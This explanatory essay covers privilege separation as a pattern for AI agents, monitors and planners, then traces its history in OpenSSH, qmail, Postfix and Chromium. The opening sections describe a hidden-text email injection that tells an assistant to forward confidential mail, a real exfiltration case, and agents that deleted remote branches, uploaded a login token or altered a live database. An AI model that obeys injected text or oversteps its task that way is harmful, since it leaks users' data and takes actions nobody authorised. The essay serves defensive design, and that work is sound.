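# Privilege separation as a design pattern for trusted AI monitors and planners

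## What is privilege separation, and why apply it to AI oversight?

Privilege separation is a way of building software so that only a small part holds special powers, while the part that handles input from strangers holds few or none. The two parts affect each other only through a narrow set of messages. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) set out the method in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* and applied it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Builders of AI systems have since borrowed it because an AI system that acts for a user, much like a login server, needs power to do its job and has to read whatever strangers send.

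Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns its customers with the example of an assistant that can read a user's email and send replies. The user asks it to go through recent messages and answer any meeting requests. One message looks like a vendor's inquiry, but its sender has added a line in white text ordering the assistant to forward every email that contains the word "confidential" to an outside address. The user cannot see the line, but the model processes it along with everything else. If the model complies, it forwards the confidential mail before the first reply is ready.

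### One model that both reads and acts

The assistant is an LLM agent, which is a large language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands and changing records. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, which is a request written in an agreed format, the surrounding program carries it out. For example, a tool call might request that a given message be sent to a given address. The program returns the result to the model as more text, and the model continues from there.

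So the user's task and the stranger's email end up in the same prompt. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model may then follow instructions in the content as if the user had given them. Text planted for this purpose is called a prompt injection. Developers train models to give the user's words more weight than text from a web page, but this learned tendency doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore injected instructions.

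In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) imagined a stranger's email telling an assistant named Marvin to delete all of its owner's messages. In one of the real cases that followed, the security firm PromptArmor found that a single untrusted email could make the AI in Superhuman, a mail product, send an attacker the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial and medical ones. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison (2026) traced the leak to an overly broad rule about which outside sites the product could contact. Superhuman fixed the problem promptly.

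*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists the three ingredients that make this sort of theft possible: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An email assistant has all three by design. Removing one would stop the theft, but an assistant that cannot read mail from strangers, or cannot send mail, would be much less useful. Privilege separation aims to keep all three in the system without giving all three to any one model.

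It is unclear whether better training could make privilege separation unnecessary. In November 2025 Anthropic tested its browser agent against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and adapted as it went. On its own, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the attacker's goal in 8.0% of attacks, and the company's improved safeguards reduced this to 1.4%. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, a stranger who sent fifty messages would have about an even chance of getting one through. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Models have improved since. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". But in summer 2026 Anthropic still called prompt injection the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser on one of its help pages.

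There is also an old objection to relying on tests of this kind for security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, describes "tiger teams" that tested computer systems by trying to break into them. Such a team can find flaws, but if it fails to break in, one can conclude only that "the security state of the system is unknown". A low attack success rate is worth having, but it covers only the attacks in the test, and later attackers may try others.

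### Least privilege and the confused deputy

A privilege, as Provos and colleagues define it, is a security attribute that certain operations require. The assistant has at least two: permission to read the mailbox and permission to send from it. Under the principle of least privilege, every program should have only the privileges it needs to do its job. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Two years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder included it in a list of design principles that engineers still use. Two other principles on the list are relevant here. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protection's design as small and simple as possible, since someone has to inspect all of it. Complete mediation means checking every access to every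 object.

Least privilege alone does not protect the email assistant. Even if the assistant can only read and send email, the white text works as well as before, because the assistant needs both permissions to do its job. Provos and colleagues noted the same problem with login servers, where an attacker who takes over a program that follows least privilege perfectly still gains whatever privileges the program needed.

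The failure in the email case is called the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes a compiler that had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user asked it to write debugging output to a file in that directory that happened to hold the company's billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. The compiler had authority from both the user and its own special permission, and it had no way to keep the two apart.

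The email assistant is a confused deputy in this sense. Nobody steals a password, and the mail server's check passes because the assistant has permission to send mail, but the assistant uses that permission on behalf of someone who has none. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that names an object and authorises its holder to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would have written debugging output only where the user could write. The equivalent for email would be a token for replying to one correspondent, instead of permission to write to anyone.

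### What a trusted part has to satisfy

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but the operating systems of the day could not isolate them from one another because their designers had planned for accidents, not deliberate attacks. Anderson's panel proposed that every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program should pass through a single check against a list of what the program's user may do. The panel called this concept a reference monitor and set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it.

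The check must be tamper-proof, because it offers no protection if an attacker can alter it. It must always be invoked; if designers exempt some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements. The check must also be small enough that analysis and tests are certain to cover all of it, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two requirements.

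Anderson then measured Honeywell's GCOS III, an operating system in use at the time, against this standard. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even while working on a user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the check would not have met the standard either, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams had already broken into it.

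A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that enforces its security policy. In GCOS III, that included nearly everything. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* follows the National Security Agency's usage, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In his example, an agency employee caught selling cryptographic keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. Calling a component trusted therefore means that the system's security depends on it, which can be a criticism.

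By this definition, the single-model email assistant is trusted once it has the tool for sending mail, regardless of how reliable people think it is. Telling it in the prompt to ignore orders from strangers does not change that, because "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism" (*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, 2026).

### Dividing the assistant

Privilege separation shrinks the trusted computing base by splitting a program into two parts. In the general design of Provos and colleagues, the larger part handles outside input and has no special privileges. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the smaller part, which checks the request and carries it out only if it is permissible at that point. The designer assumes that an attacker may take over the larger part completely. If the division works, that attacker can disrupt only their own session.

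*Twin Agent* (2026) applies the scheme to language models and cites the 2003 paper as its precursor. It defines the privileged agent's action as a function of several inputs, and the input for untrusted information is the empty set. A second agent reads the untrusted material and can take no privileged action. Willison's dual-LLM pattern is an early form of this, in which a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. For the email assistant, the division is as follows.

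| Component | User's request | Strangers' messages | Can send mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | reads | reads | yes |
| Privileged model | reads | does not read | yes |
| Quarantined model | receives only the question put to it | reads | no |

The protection now depends on the interface between the last two rows. Provos and colleagues warn that its design matters because an attacker who controls the unprivileged part will attack the interface next. If the quarantined model summarizes the vendor's email in free text, the summary can carry the order to forward confidential mail to the privileged model, and the separation achieves very little. If the interface accepts only a date and a time, the attacker can still cause a meeting to be scheduled at a bad hour but can't request anything else.

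### Deciding beforehand and judging afterwards

Oversight of an agent can happen at two points. A planner decides which tools the agent will call, and in what order. In the designs that *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* analyses, a trusted planner fixes the whole plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted content. For the email task, the plan might be to fetch the new messages, extract the proposed times, check the calendar and reply to each sender. The vendor's hidden line can't add a forwarding step because the plan is already fixed, but it may still affect the values used in the existing steps.

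Planning first makes an agent less flexible. *Twin Agent* points out that it works badly for long tasks such as software engineering, where the agent has to keep looking at results and revising its approach. Even the email assistant has this problem when its user says "do whatever Julia asks in her last message", because no one can write that plan without reading the message.

A monitor works later, after an action is proposed and before it is executed, which is where Anderson put the reference monitor. It need not be a model. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) studies a monitor that follows fixed rules. It withdraws certain tools once the agent has read untrusted content, restores them after a trusted input or at the start of a new session, and may check each request against a list, such as one of approved payees. Rules like these can be simple enough to verify, but they are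 not much use for deciding whether an instruction to "clean up old branches" allowed an agent to delete the copies on a shared server.

An AI monitor, a model that judges another model's proposed actions and can block them, is meant for such questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent, in which a separate model call evaluates the riskier actions before they run. Users had been accepting 93% of the requests put to them, so human approval had become something of a formality. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans on August 14, 2026, so many people now rely on an AI monitor. The monitor fills the role of a reference monitor, but no one can inspect a language model exhaustively, as Anderson's third requirement demands.

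Designers can use both roles together. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes a system in which a planner drafts actions, a policy gate approves or rejects them, an executor performs only the approved ones, and an auditor reviews the record on a schedule. This follows an accounting rule, much older than computers, that no one party should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. The paper also notes that the rule offers little protection if agents can route approvals through one another.

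### Misled, or wrong on its own account

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: prompt injection, going further than the user wanted, misjudging what an action will affect, and pursuing a goal of its own. Only prompt injection requires an outsider. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice, but it had many examples of overreach. Its agents had deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database.

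The planner and the monitor do not address these two reasons for distrust equally. Keeping strangers' text away from the planner addresses only the first, because a planner that has never read a hostile email can still misunderstand its user and plan to cancel the wrong meetings. The monitor can block a bad action whatever caused it, provided it recognises the action as bad.

James Anderson's 1972 panel used "malicious user" for both the foreign agent and the disgruntled employee, to avoid futile arguments about motive. That approach seems right for the untrusted side of an AI system, because the designer can assume that the untrusted component may send anything. The cause of the misbehavior matters more when choosing the trusted component. One model can fill both the privileged and quarantined positions if the threat is prompt injection, because the privileged copy never receives the hostile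 text. But if the worry is the model's own errors or goals, using it as both agent and monitor puts the same fault on both sides of the interface.

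## How did OpenSSH divide a program, and what did the division contain?

OpenSSH's server must accept data from anyone who connects and be able to start a session as any user of the machine. Until 2002, one process did both jobs for each connection. It ran as root, the Unix account with full control of the machine, so an exploitable error anywhere in its code could give an attacker that control.

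Some servers avoid this by giving up root early. The OpenSSH developer Damien Miller gives the example of the Apache web server in his 2007 conference talk, *Security Measures in OpenSSH*. Apache uses root to open its network port, log files and keys, then drops the privilege before it reads any network data. OpenSSH can't do this because it needs root throughout a connection, for instance to open a terminal or to sign a key exchange when the two sides renew their encryption keys.

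Confining the whole server from outside doesn't work well either, as Provos and colleagues explain. The operating system's confinement tools can't detect whether a user has logged in, so they would have to allow everything any logged-in user might do. An attacker who took over the server could do all of it.

### The monitor process and its child

Provos and colleagues split the server into separate processes, using a boundary that Unix already enforces. For each connection, a privileged monitor process starts a child. The child switches to an otherwise unused account and makes an empty, read-only directory the root of its file system, which leaves it no files to open. It then handles all the network traffic, including parsing, decryption and decompression, while the monitor waits for requests.

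The monitor process accepts only the requests on a short list, and the list changes as the login proceeds.

| Stage | Requests the monitor process accepts |
|---|---|
| Key exchange | Fetch key-exchange parameters (once); sign the exchange (once) |
| User name | Look up the user name (once) |
| Authentication | Check a password, or check a public key and a signature made with it |
| Session | Renew the keys; open or close a terminal |

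If the child sends an invalid request, the monitor process terminates. This doesn't affect legitimate users, because a correctly working child never sends one.

Provos and colleagues distinguish three kinds of request by what the child process gets back. Most requests are for information, such as whether a password is correct. A capability request returns a file descriptor, a handle to something the monitor process has already opened, such as a terminal. The child can use that terminal but can't open others. Granting access this way is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy.

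A change of identity is the hardest of the three to carry out. After a login the child should run as the user, but Unix lets only root move a process to another account. Before the child exits, it exports its keys, message counters, buffered data and compression state. The monitor process waits for it to exit, then starts a new child, which switches to the user's account and uses the exported state to continue the same encrypted connection.

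Signing is a request for information, and it shows why the choice of requests matters. A server proves its identity to clients by signing part of the key exchange with its private key. If the child held that key, an attacker who took over the child could copy it and impersonate the server for as long as the key stayed in use. Instead, the child sends the monitor a hash, a short digest of the values the client and server have exchanged, and receives a signature. According to MIT's lecture notes *Privilege separation in OpenSSH*, an attacker in control of the child could still use signatures to impersonate the server in another current connection, but not in future ones.

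### One password login

Suppose a user named Alice logs in with a password. When her client program connects, the server creates a monitor process and a child process for her connection. The child needs certain numbers from a system file to set up encryption, but it can't open the file, so it requests them from the monitor. It then requests a signature from the monitor and forwards it to Alice's client, which can use it to check that it has reached the right server.

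Alice's client sends her user name over the encrypted connection. The child passes the name to the monitor process, which stores it and reports whether the account may log in. If the account may not log in, the exchange continues as usual but every login attempt fails.

The child then forwards Alice's password to the monitor process, which checks it against the password database and returns only success or failure. On success, the old child exports its state and exits, and a new child starts under Alice's account. The new child requests a terminal and receives the handle, and Alice gets her command prompt.

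An attacker who took over the first child partway through the login could report that Alice had logged in, but this would achieve nothing because the monitor process relies on its own check. The attacker could also submit guesses at Alice's password, but anyone can do that by trying to log in.

### What the division cost

Privilege separation required changes to about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines, or 2%, and about 3,000 new lines for the monitor process and for packing up data to send between processes. Many of the changes only wrapped an existing function call so that the monitor would run the function.

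Privilege separation did not noticeably slow OpenSSH. On a 1.13 GHz Pentium III laptop, a login with compression took 0.777 seconds, compared with 0.775 before the change, and a compressed 10-megabyte transfer took 4.243 seconds, compared with 4.229. Both differences are within the reported margins of error. Bulk data never crosses the interface, so the split adds almost no work after login.

The division added some complexity, mostly in exporting the child's state. The compression library, zlib, could not save its state, so the developers wrote a memory manager that kept zlib's data in memory shared with the monitor process. MIT's notes describe that code as complex, with bugs of its own. The developers removed it in 2016, having decided that compression before login was undesirable anyway.

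After the split, 17,589 of the counted lines of code (67.7%) ran without privileges and 8,391 (32.3%) ran with them. These totals include outside libraries. About three quarters of OpenSSH's own code ran without privileges. All the privileged code had to be trusted, but the monitor accounted for only 900 lines of it. Nearly half belonged to OpenSSL, a cryptography library maintained by another project.

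### The flaws that the split would have contained

Provos and colleagues worked out what an attacker would have gained from each of five serious flaws in OpenSSH or its libraries if privilege separation had been in place.

| Flaw | Reachable | Attacker's gain without the split | Attacker's gain with the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow in code that checks packets | Before login | Root | The confined child |
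| Memory error in zlib | Before login | Possibly root | The confined child |
| Error in challenge-response login | Before login | Root | The confined child |
| Off-by-one error in code for data channels | After login | Root | The user's own privileges |
| Error in passing Kerberos login tickets | After login | Root | The user's own privileges |

The zlib flaw is a good argument for privilege separation, because no amount of care with OpenSSH's own code would have found it. The challenge-response and Kerberos flaws are a better test, because they were discovered after the split was built and so could not have influenced its design.

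In June 2002, before the details of the challenge-response flaw were public, users learned that turning on privilege separation would make them immune to "at least one remote hole". Some were alarmed and wondered how many holes there were. Kletnieks (2002), in *OpenSSH Vulns (new?) Priv seperation*, replied on a security mailing list that the feature stopped entire classes of attack, including ones nobody had found yet.

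The split was meant to keep attackers from getting root, but Marchenko and Karp point out in *Structuring Protocol Implementations to Protect Sensitive Data* that this is not enough to protect users' data. The child handles the keys that encrypt a session, so an attacker who controls the child may be able to read that session without getting root.

### Are errors spread evenly over the code?

Provos and colleagues estimated from the line counts that two thirds of newly found errors would no longer give an attacker extra privileges. They called this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it assumes errors are spread fairly evenly over the code.

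All five flaws in the table were in the unprivileged part. That is better than the estimate but could easily be luck, because if each flaw had a 67.7% chance of being there, all five would be there about one time in seven. Miller had a longer record in 2007 and reported that the split had made all but one of the bugs found since early 2002 less serious. Making a bug less serious is a weaker result than fully containing it, and Miller was judging a program he helped write. Still, one exception in five years suggests that the 67.7% estimate was too low.

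This is not surprising, because the developers chose which code to put where. Code that parses packets has to handle whatever a stranger sends, so an error there is more likely to be exploitable than one in code strangers cannot reach. Nearly all of the packet handling went into the child, so even if errors were spread evenly through the program, the child would likely contain more than its share of the exploitable ones.

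The line count can also make the privileged third look safer than it is. When a user logs in with a key instead of a password, the monitor process has to verify a signature from a client that may be hostile. OpenSSH originally left this to OpenSSL, which used nearly 300 lines of code to parse a complicated data format. Those lines were only about 1% of the total, but an attacker could reach them before logging in. The developers replaced them with a minimal version that accepts only fixed formats, and Miller lists seven published flaws that OpenSSH avoided as a result.

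### Restricting the child further

Provos and colleagues assumed that the operating system was secure. This is a big assumption, because an attacker in control of the child could gain root through a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, without involving the monitor process. A critic on a mailing list asked whether the split would protect anyone from this. Miller (2007), in *PrivSep*, answered "No", but added that it reduced the risk "a little" because the child could reach less of the system than an ordinary program could.

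OpenSSH 5.9 improved on this by putting the child in a sandbox, which restricts the requests a process can make to the kernel. Miller told iTnews, for *OpenSSH released, plays in sandbox*, that the child could no longer open its own network connections, start processes or make many other system calls. On Linux, according to JFrog's *Examining OpenSSH Sandboxing and Privilege Separation*, the kernel checks each call against a list, refuses attempts to open files, and kills the process if it makes a call that the list doesn't cover. The sandbox also dealt with a weakness acknowledged in the 2003 paper, that a hijacked child could connect to other machines on the local network that trusted the server's address.

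A bug in version 9.1 later showed the value of both layers. The code could free the same memory twice, and anyone on the network could trigger this before logging in. OpenSSH's security page says that the bug was probably not exploitable, and that it was in the unprivileged child process, which is sandboxed on most major platforms. Without the split, the bug would have been in a process running as root.

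Over time, the developers also removed ways to run OpenSSH without these protections. According to its release notes, version 7.5 in 2017 made privilege separation mandatory, which had been the default for almost 15 years. If the Linux sandbox failed to start, the server still logged the error and continued without it. Version 10.4, released in July 2026, made this failure fatal (OpenSSH, 2026).

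### A flaw in the trusted part

On July 1, 2024, the project disclosed CVE-2024-6387, a flaw that the split did not contain. The server gives each client a limited time to log in. When the time runs out, the operating system interrupts the process and runs a short routine called a signal handler. The handler must not use any function that the interrupted code might have been halfway through, such as memory allocation, because this can corrupt the data that function was changing. OpenSSH's handler wrote a log message, which allocated memory on Linux systems with the widely used GNU C library.

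The developers first fixed this fault in 2006. A later edit accidentally removed the fix, and for more than three years every portable version, from 8.5p1 to 9.7p1, lacked it.

The faulty handler ran in privileged code, outside the sandbox, so an attacker could gain root without logging in or first taking over the child. The security firm Qualys discovered the flaw and demonstrated an attack on 32-bit Linux that took six to eight hours on average under laboratory conditions. OpenSSH (2024) rated the flaw critical and fixed it in version 9.8.

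A week later, the researcher known as Solar Designer, who had reviewed Qualys's findings, reported the same kind of fault in the child, which allowed something close to a controlled comparison. OpenSSH 8.7 and 8.8 called a cleanup function from the child's signal handler (Solar Designer, 2024, *CVE-2024-6387*). The function was safe in practice as OpenSSH shipped it, but Red Hat, which distributes its own version of Linux, had added auditing code that made it unsafe. The fix was to make the handler exit immediately without any cleanup.

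The two faults were in the same program and involved the same timer. The one in privileged code could give an attacker root, while Red Hat rated the one in the child only "Moderate" because any attack would be limited to an unprivileged process. This difference in harm is expected from the 2003 design, but it is based on analysis of the code, since nobody had tried to exploit the flaw in the child when Solar Designer wrote.

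### What the monitor process still has to get right

The trusted component can also have flaws that don't involve memory. In 2015 the project fixed a logic error that could, in some builds, let people log in as root with a password when the administrator had forbidden it. The monitor process decides who may log in, so if it applies the wrong rule, the wrong person gets in even when the division works as designed. The requests between the monitor process and the child can also have flaws, such as one the project fixed in 2006.

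Sun Microsystems, which maintained its own version of OpenSSH, thought the boundary was in the wrong place. *Sun's Alternative "Privilege Separation" for OpenSSH* (2008) notes that the monitor reads the files listing each user's authorised keys and calls outside login modules. An attacker can exploit an error in any of that code as easily as in an undivided server. Sun concluded that splitting up the login stage was not worth the trouble. Its version kept full privileges until the user had logged in and separated only the session that followed. This reduced the monitor's special requests from about 20 kinds to 5, although the monitor also had to process the standard messages for renewing keys.

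Sun was right about the code that remained privileged, but its remedy looks worse than the problem. Sun's design had a smaller interface, but its server kept all its privileges until login, which moved the code that strangers can reach back to the privileged side. Three of the five flaws that Provos and colleagues examined were reachable before login, so Sun's design would have contained only the other two.

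### Separate programs

For two decades, the monitor process and the child ran the same program. In a 2007 talk, Miller acknowledged two drawbacks of this design. The monitor contained a lot of code that it never used but an attacker might. It also read the child's requests with the same buffer code that the child used for network data, so a single bug there could compromise both. Writing a separate version of the buffer code would avoid the shared bug but give attackers more code to examine, and Miller wasn't sure it would be an improvement.

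Miller suggested separate programs in the same talk, but the work did not begin until 2024. In *Splitting sshd*, Miller (2024) announced that the server was now two programs, a small listener that accepts connections and a second program that handles each session. The listener no longer needs to implement any of the SSH protocol. The split appeared in version 9.8, which also removed the last support for turning privilege separation off. The eventual aim was to put privileged and unprivileged code in entirely separate programs.

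Two weeks after that release, *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8* (Miller, 2024) listed the separate programs still to be created: one for the child process before login, one for the child process after login, and one for a helper that would handle login modules. Version 10.0 completed the first of these by moving the login code into its own program (OpenSSH, 2025). That program does not share a memory layout with the code that runs the rest of the connection, and the system unloads it once the user has logged in. Version 10.4 added stricter checks on the state that the separated processes pass to one another.

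None of this would have prevented the 2024 flaw by itself, since a small privileged program can also contain a bad signal handler, but it does leave less privileged code to inspect. The 17-year delay came partly from dividing an existing program, because keeping everything in one program had made the original split easier to build and easy to switch off. Miller thought separation was cleaner when designers planned for it from the start, and gave the mail server Postfix as a good example.

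## How did mail servers and web browsers choose what to trust?

The designers of Postfix and the slightly older qmail planned for privilege separation from the start. Both programs are mail servers, which accept email from other computers and deliver it to mailboxes or pass it on. They were meant to replace Sendmail, the dominant mail server of the 1990s, which ran entirely as root. Daniel J. Bernstein, a mathematician, started writing qmail in 1995 because any minor bug in Sendmail's 41,000 lines could give an attacker control of the whole machine. In *The qmail security guarantee*, Bernstein notes that people found fourteen security holes in Sendmail over the next two years.

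### Mail servers made of small programs

Bernstein divided the work among programs that run under different accounts.

| qmail program | Account | Job |
|---|---|---|
| qmail-smtpd | qmaild | Receive mail from the network |
| qmail-queue | Its owner's, whoever starts it | Store each message in the queue |
| qmail-send | qmails | Manage the queue and choose a route |
| qmail-rspawn, qmail-remote | qmailr | Send mail to other computers |
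| qmail-lspawn | root | Start local deliveries |
| qmail-local | The recipient's | Write the message to the mailbox |

In qmail, only qmail-lspawn and a startup program run as root. An example in qmail's documentation follows a message to a user named Joe. The receiving program checks that the server accepts mail for Joe's domain, and qmail-queue saves the message to disk. The queue manager finds that the domain is local and sends a delivery command to qmail-lspawn. qmail-lspawn checks that Joe has an account, that the account isn't root and that Joe owns his home directory, then starts qmail-local as Joe.

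This last step saves a lot of code. Users can leave instructions for their own mail, such as running a program on each message, and Sendmail had long and buggy routines for tracking which user was responsible for which instruction. Because qmail-local already runs as Joe, the operating system refuses anything Joe isn't allowed to do.

Postfix has a similar layout. One server process receives network mail and makes basic checks. A second adds missing headers and writes the message to a queue as a single file. A queue manager then calls separate programs for local and remote delivery. No direct path leads from the network to the sensitive local delivery program. According to Postfix, the processes often pass each other only a file name and a list of recipients or a status. The documentation for Postfix 3.11.0 still shows this arrangement for receiving mail.

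Postfix's programs don't trust the queue files or each other's messages. For example, a queue file has no field for "deliver this to a command", so an attacker who controls an earlier process can't insert that instruction. The local delivery program tries to base such decisions on information it has obtained itself, much as OpenSSH's monitor process relies on its own password check.

Local users also need a way to submit mail. Bernstein made qmail-queue a set-uid program, which runs with its owner's privileges whoever starts it. Postfix's developers considered set-uid the biggest mistake in the history of Unix, and at first let every local user write to a submission directory instead. Postfix's early security overview explains that users could fill the directory with garbage or interfere with one another's messages, so the developers switched to a small helper program that runs with a group's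 privileges.

### Bernstein's dissent

Bernstein, who wrote qmail, later rejected part of the reasoning behind it. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007), he called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong" and listed it among the distractions that keep programmers from building secure software.

Bernstein reasons that if programmers make one bug in every N words of code, a computer with 10,000N words has about 10,000 bugs, and some of them are security holes. He sees three ways to reduce the number of holes: make fewer bugs per word, write fewer words, or reduce the amount of trusted code. He calls code untrusted only if it can't violate the user's security requirements, whatever it does. Taking away a program's privileges doesn't necessarily make it untrusted in this sense.

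Bernstein's example is a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up the network addresses of websites. Researchers had confined it so that it couldn't read the user's disk. A bug in the lookup code still let an attacker take over the helper, falsify later lookups and steal the user's web connections. Programmers had to fix the bug whether or not the helper was confined, so in Bernstein's view the confinement had achieved nothing.

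Bernstein applied the same test to qmail. An intruder in qmail-remote could steal and corrupt all outgoing mail, which is a disaster for users even if, as the documentation had said, an intruder who controlled several of qmail's programs still couldn't take over the system. Almost all of qmail's code could affect some user's files or mail, so almost all of it was trusted. Bernstein concluded that qmail had stayed secure because it had few bugs, and that its division of privilege "didn't help at all". The program had about 124,500 words of code, compared with 232,000 in a Sendmail release of the same year. Bernstein knew of four bugs in the 1.0 releases, none of them a security hole.

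Bernstein still recommends separation in some cases, such as a very strict sandbox for a program that converts a compressed JPEG image to plain pixels. The sandbox lets the program only read one image, write one result and use a limited amount of memory. An attacker who takes over the program can choose the pixels, but could have done that anyway by sending a different picture. The converter is therefore untrusted code, and its bugs no longer matter for security.

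The Netscape helper fails this test because it handles data from many sources, and one source can use it to alter another's data. Bernstein advises processing each source separately and combining the results as late as possible. In a mail reader, for instance, each message may control its own line in the list of subjects but not the other lines.

### The bug that was published in 2005

In 1997 Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail, and he raised this to $1,000 in the 2007 paper. The closest anyone had come by then was in 2005, when the researcher Georgi Guninski reported integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for its storage and wraps round to a small one. Bernstein denied that this was a security hole, because administrators limit qmail-smtpd's memory, so the number could never get that large.

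Fifteen years later, the security firm Qualys showed in *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) that attackers could exploit the same fault in qmail-local. Every qmail package Qualys examined limited qmail-smtpd's memory, but none limited the memory of qmail-local, which also handles strangers' mail. In Debian's default installation, a remote attacker could run commands as any user except root and a few system accounts. The remedy was to set a memory limit for every qmail service or add a few lines to the shared allocation function to check sizes.

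Bernstein replied that qmail's documentation had stated the assumption about memory for many years, and he recommended running every service under a memory limit. Bernstein ran qmail this way, but most people install a package and keep its defaults.

The case partly supports Bernstein, because an attacker who can act as nearly any user can read nearly everyone's mail. But it also shows the risk of relying on a low bug count, because someone has to decide which bugs are harmless, and Bernstein misjudged one that was already public. The division that "didn't help at all" did help, because qmail-local never runs as root.

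### The case for containment

Postfix's developers assumed they would make mistakes. The first release had about 30,000 lines of code, and they thought a system that complex shouldn't depend on a single mechanism, because one error could then compromise all of it. Postfix's programs therefore run with low privileges where possible, and an intruder has to break through several of them. Stéphane Bortzmeyer complains that Bernstein's paper attacks only Sendmail and doesn't mention Postfix (Bortzmeyer, 2010, *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*). The omission matters because Postfix is the obvious comparison for judging whether containment is worth the effort.

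Bug fixes also take time to reach users. Reis, Barth and Pizano point out in *Browser Security* that many people keep running old versions of a browser after its developers have patched a flaw. A sandbox limits the harm to those people until they update. *Qmail retrospective* (2025) answers Bernstein by arguing that crashing an online shop is less bad than stealing its customers' addresses and credit cards.

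Bernstein's definition of trusted code seems useful for deciding which bugs someone must fix, but it is all or nothing. It treats a program that can misdirect some mail the same as one that can take over the machine, and an administrator has good reason to care about the difference.

### Chromium's first division

Web browsers face a harder version of the problem because they run programs written by strangers. In 2008 the major browsers still ran as a single process, usually with all the user's privileges. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, split this process in two. Barth, Jackson and Reis compare the design to OpenSSH's in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*.

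The renderer turns a web page into a picture. It parses the page, decodes images and runs scripts inside a sandbox that blocks nearly all direct access to the user's files. The browser process has the user's privileges and handles the network, the screen, saved passwords and files. The renderer has to request these services from the browser process.

The browser process limits which files a renderer can upload. A renderer allowed to upload any file could send the user's financial records to a stranger. So the browser process displays the file chooser itself and treats the user's selection as permission for that renderer to upload that file, with no extra confirmation box. This permission is close to the capability that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy.

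To test the division, Barth and colleagues took the flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari in the year to July 2008 and worked out which part of Chromium each would have been in.

| Kind of flaw | Renderer | Browser process | Unclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 87 | 33 | 9 | 129 |
| Flaws that let an attacker run code | 38 | 11 | 5 | 54 |

The sandbox would have contained the 38 flaws in the second row, or 70% of the flaws that let an attacker run code. The renderer had about 59% of Chromium's code but 78% of these flaws that were classified, so, as in OpenSSH, the dangerous errors were concentrated in the part that handles strangers' input. These figures are rough because the line counts come from Chromium and the flaws from other browsers, and because one published entry for Firefox could cover 20 or 30 separate bugs.

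Of the 11 flaws in the browser process, 8 came from passing poorly checked input to the operating system. Barth and colleagues argue that more sandboxing wouldn't have prevented these, because some part of the browser has to call the operating system. They conclude that the design already had most of the benefit sandboxing could provide.

They also gave up some protection so that existing websites would keep working. By default, plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges. The renderer could also request any web address, because ordinary pages include images and other material from many sites.

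### Site Isolation

The drawback of that second choice became clear before Chrome's first public release. The developers found that a flaw in how the renderer used an XML library let a page read content from addresses it shouldn't have had access to. The browser process blocked requests for files on the user's disk, as intended, but it fetched pages from other websites.

The 2008 design protected the user's computer from the web but did not protect websites from each other. One renderer could hold pages from several sites, and an attacker who took it over could obtain the cookies and saved passwords for all of them. Bernstein had complained a year earlier that when a browser handles two pages in a single program, nothing in the operating system stops one page from stealing the other's data.

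Ten years later, Chrome moved the boundary so that each renderer could hold pages from only one site. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes this design, in which an advertisement from another site on a news page gets its own process. The discovery of Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit how processors work ahead of the program, made the change urgent. Bernstein's preferred remedy of fewer bugs would not have helped, because Spectre could let a script read other data in its own process without any bug in the browser. Chrome's engineers found it impractical to block every variant in the script compiler, so they moved the data worth stealing to another process.

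The browser process also had to check renderers' requests more strictly. A hijacked renderer might falsely identify itself as a bank's website and request the bank's cookies. The browser process therefore keeps its own record of which site each renderer belongs to, and it can terminate a renderer that requests another site's data.

Reis and colleagues counted 94 bugs reported in Chrome between 2014 and 2018 that let one site read another's pages. The new design confines the effects of such bugs, within certain limits. Chrome received nine such reports in the six months before the change and two in the six months after it, and the design confined the effects of both later bugs. Some of the drop may have occurred because researchers had turned to more promising targets.

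The limits come mostly from compatibility. Pages may still load images, video and scripts from other sites, so these files enter the renderer. A filter blocks files it confirms are HTML, XML or JSON, the formats most likely to hold private data, but it lets a file through when it can't confirm the type. Fourteen bugs reported after the launch let attackers steal images or media from other sites.

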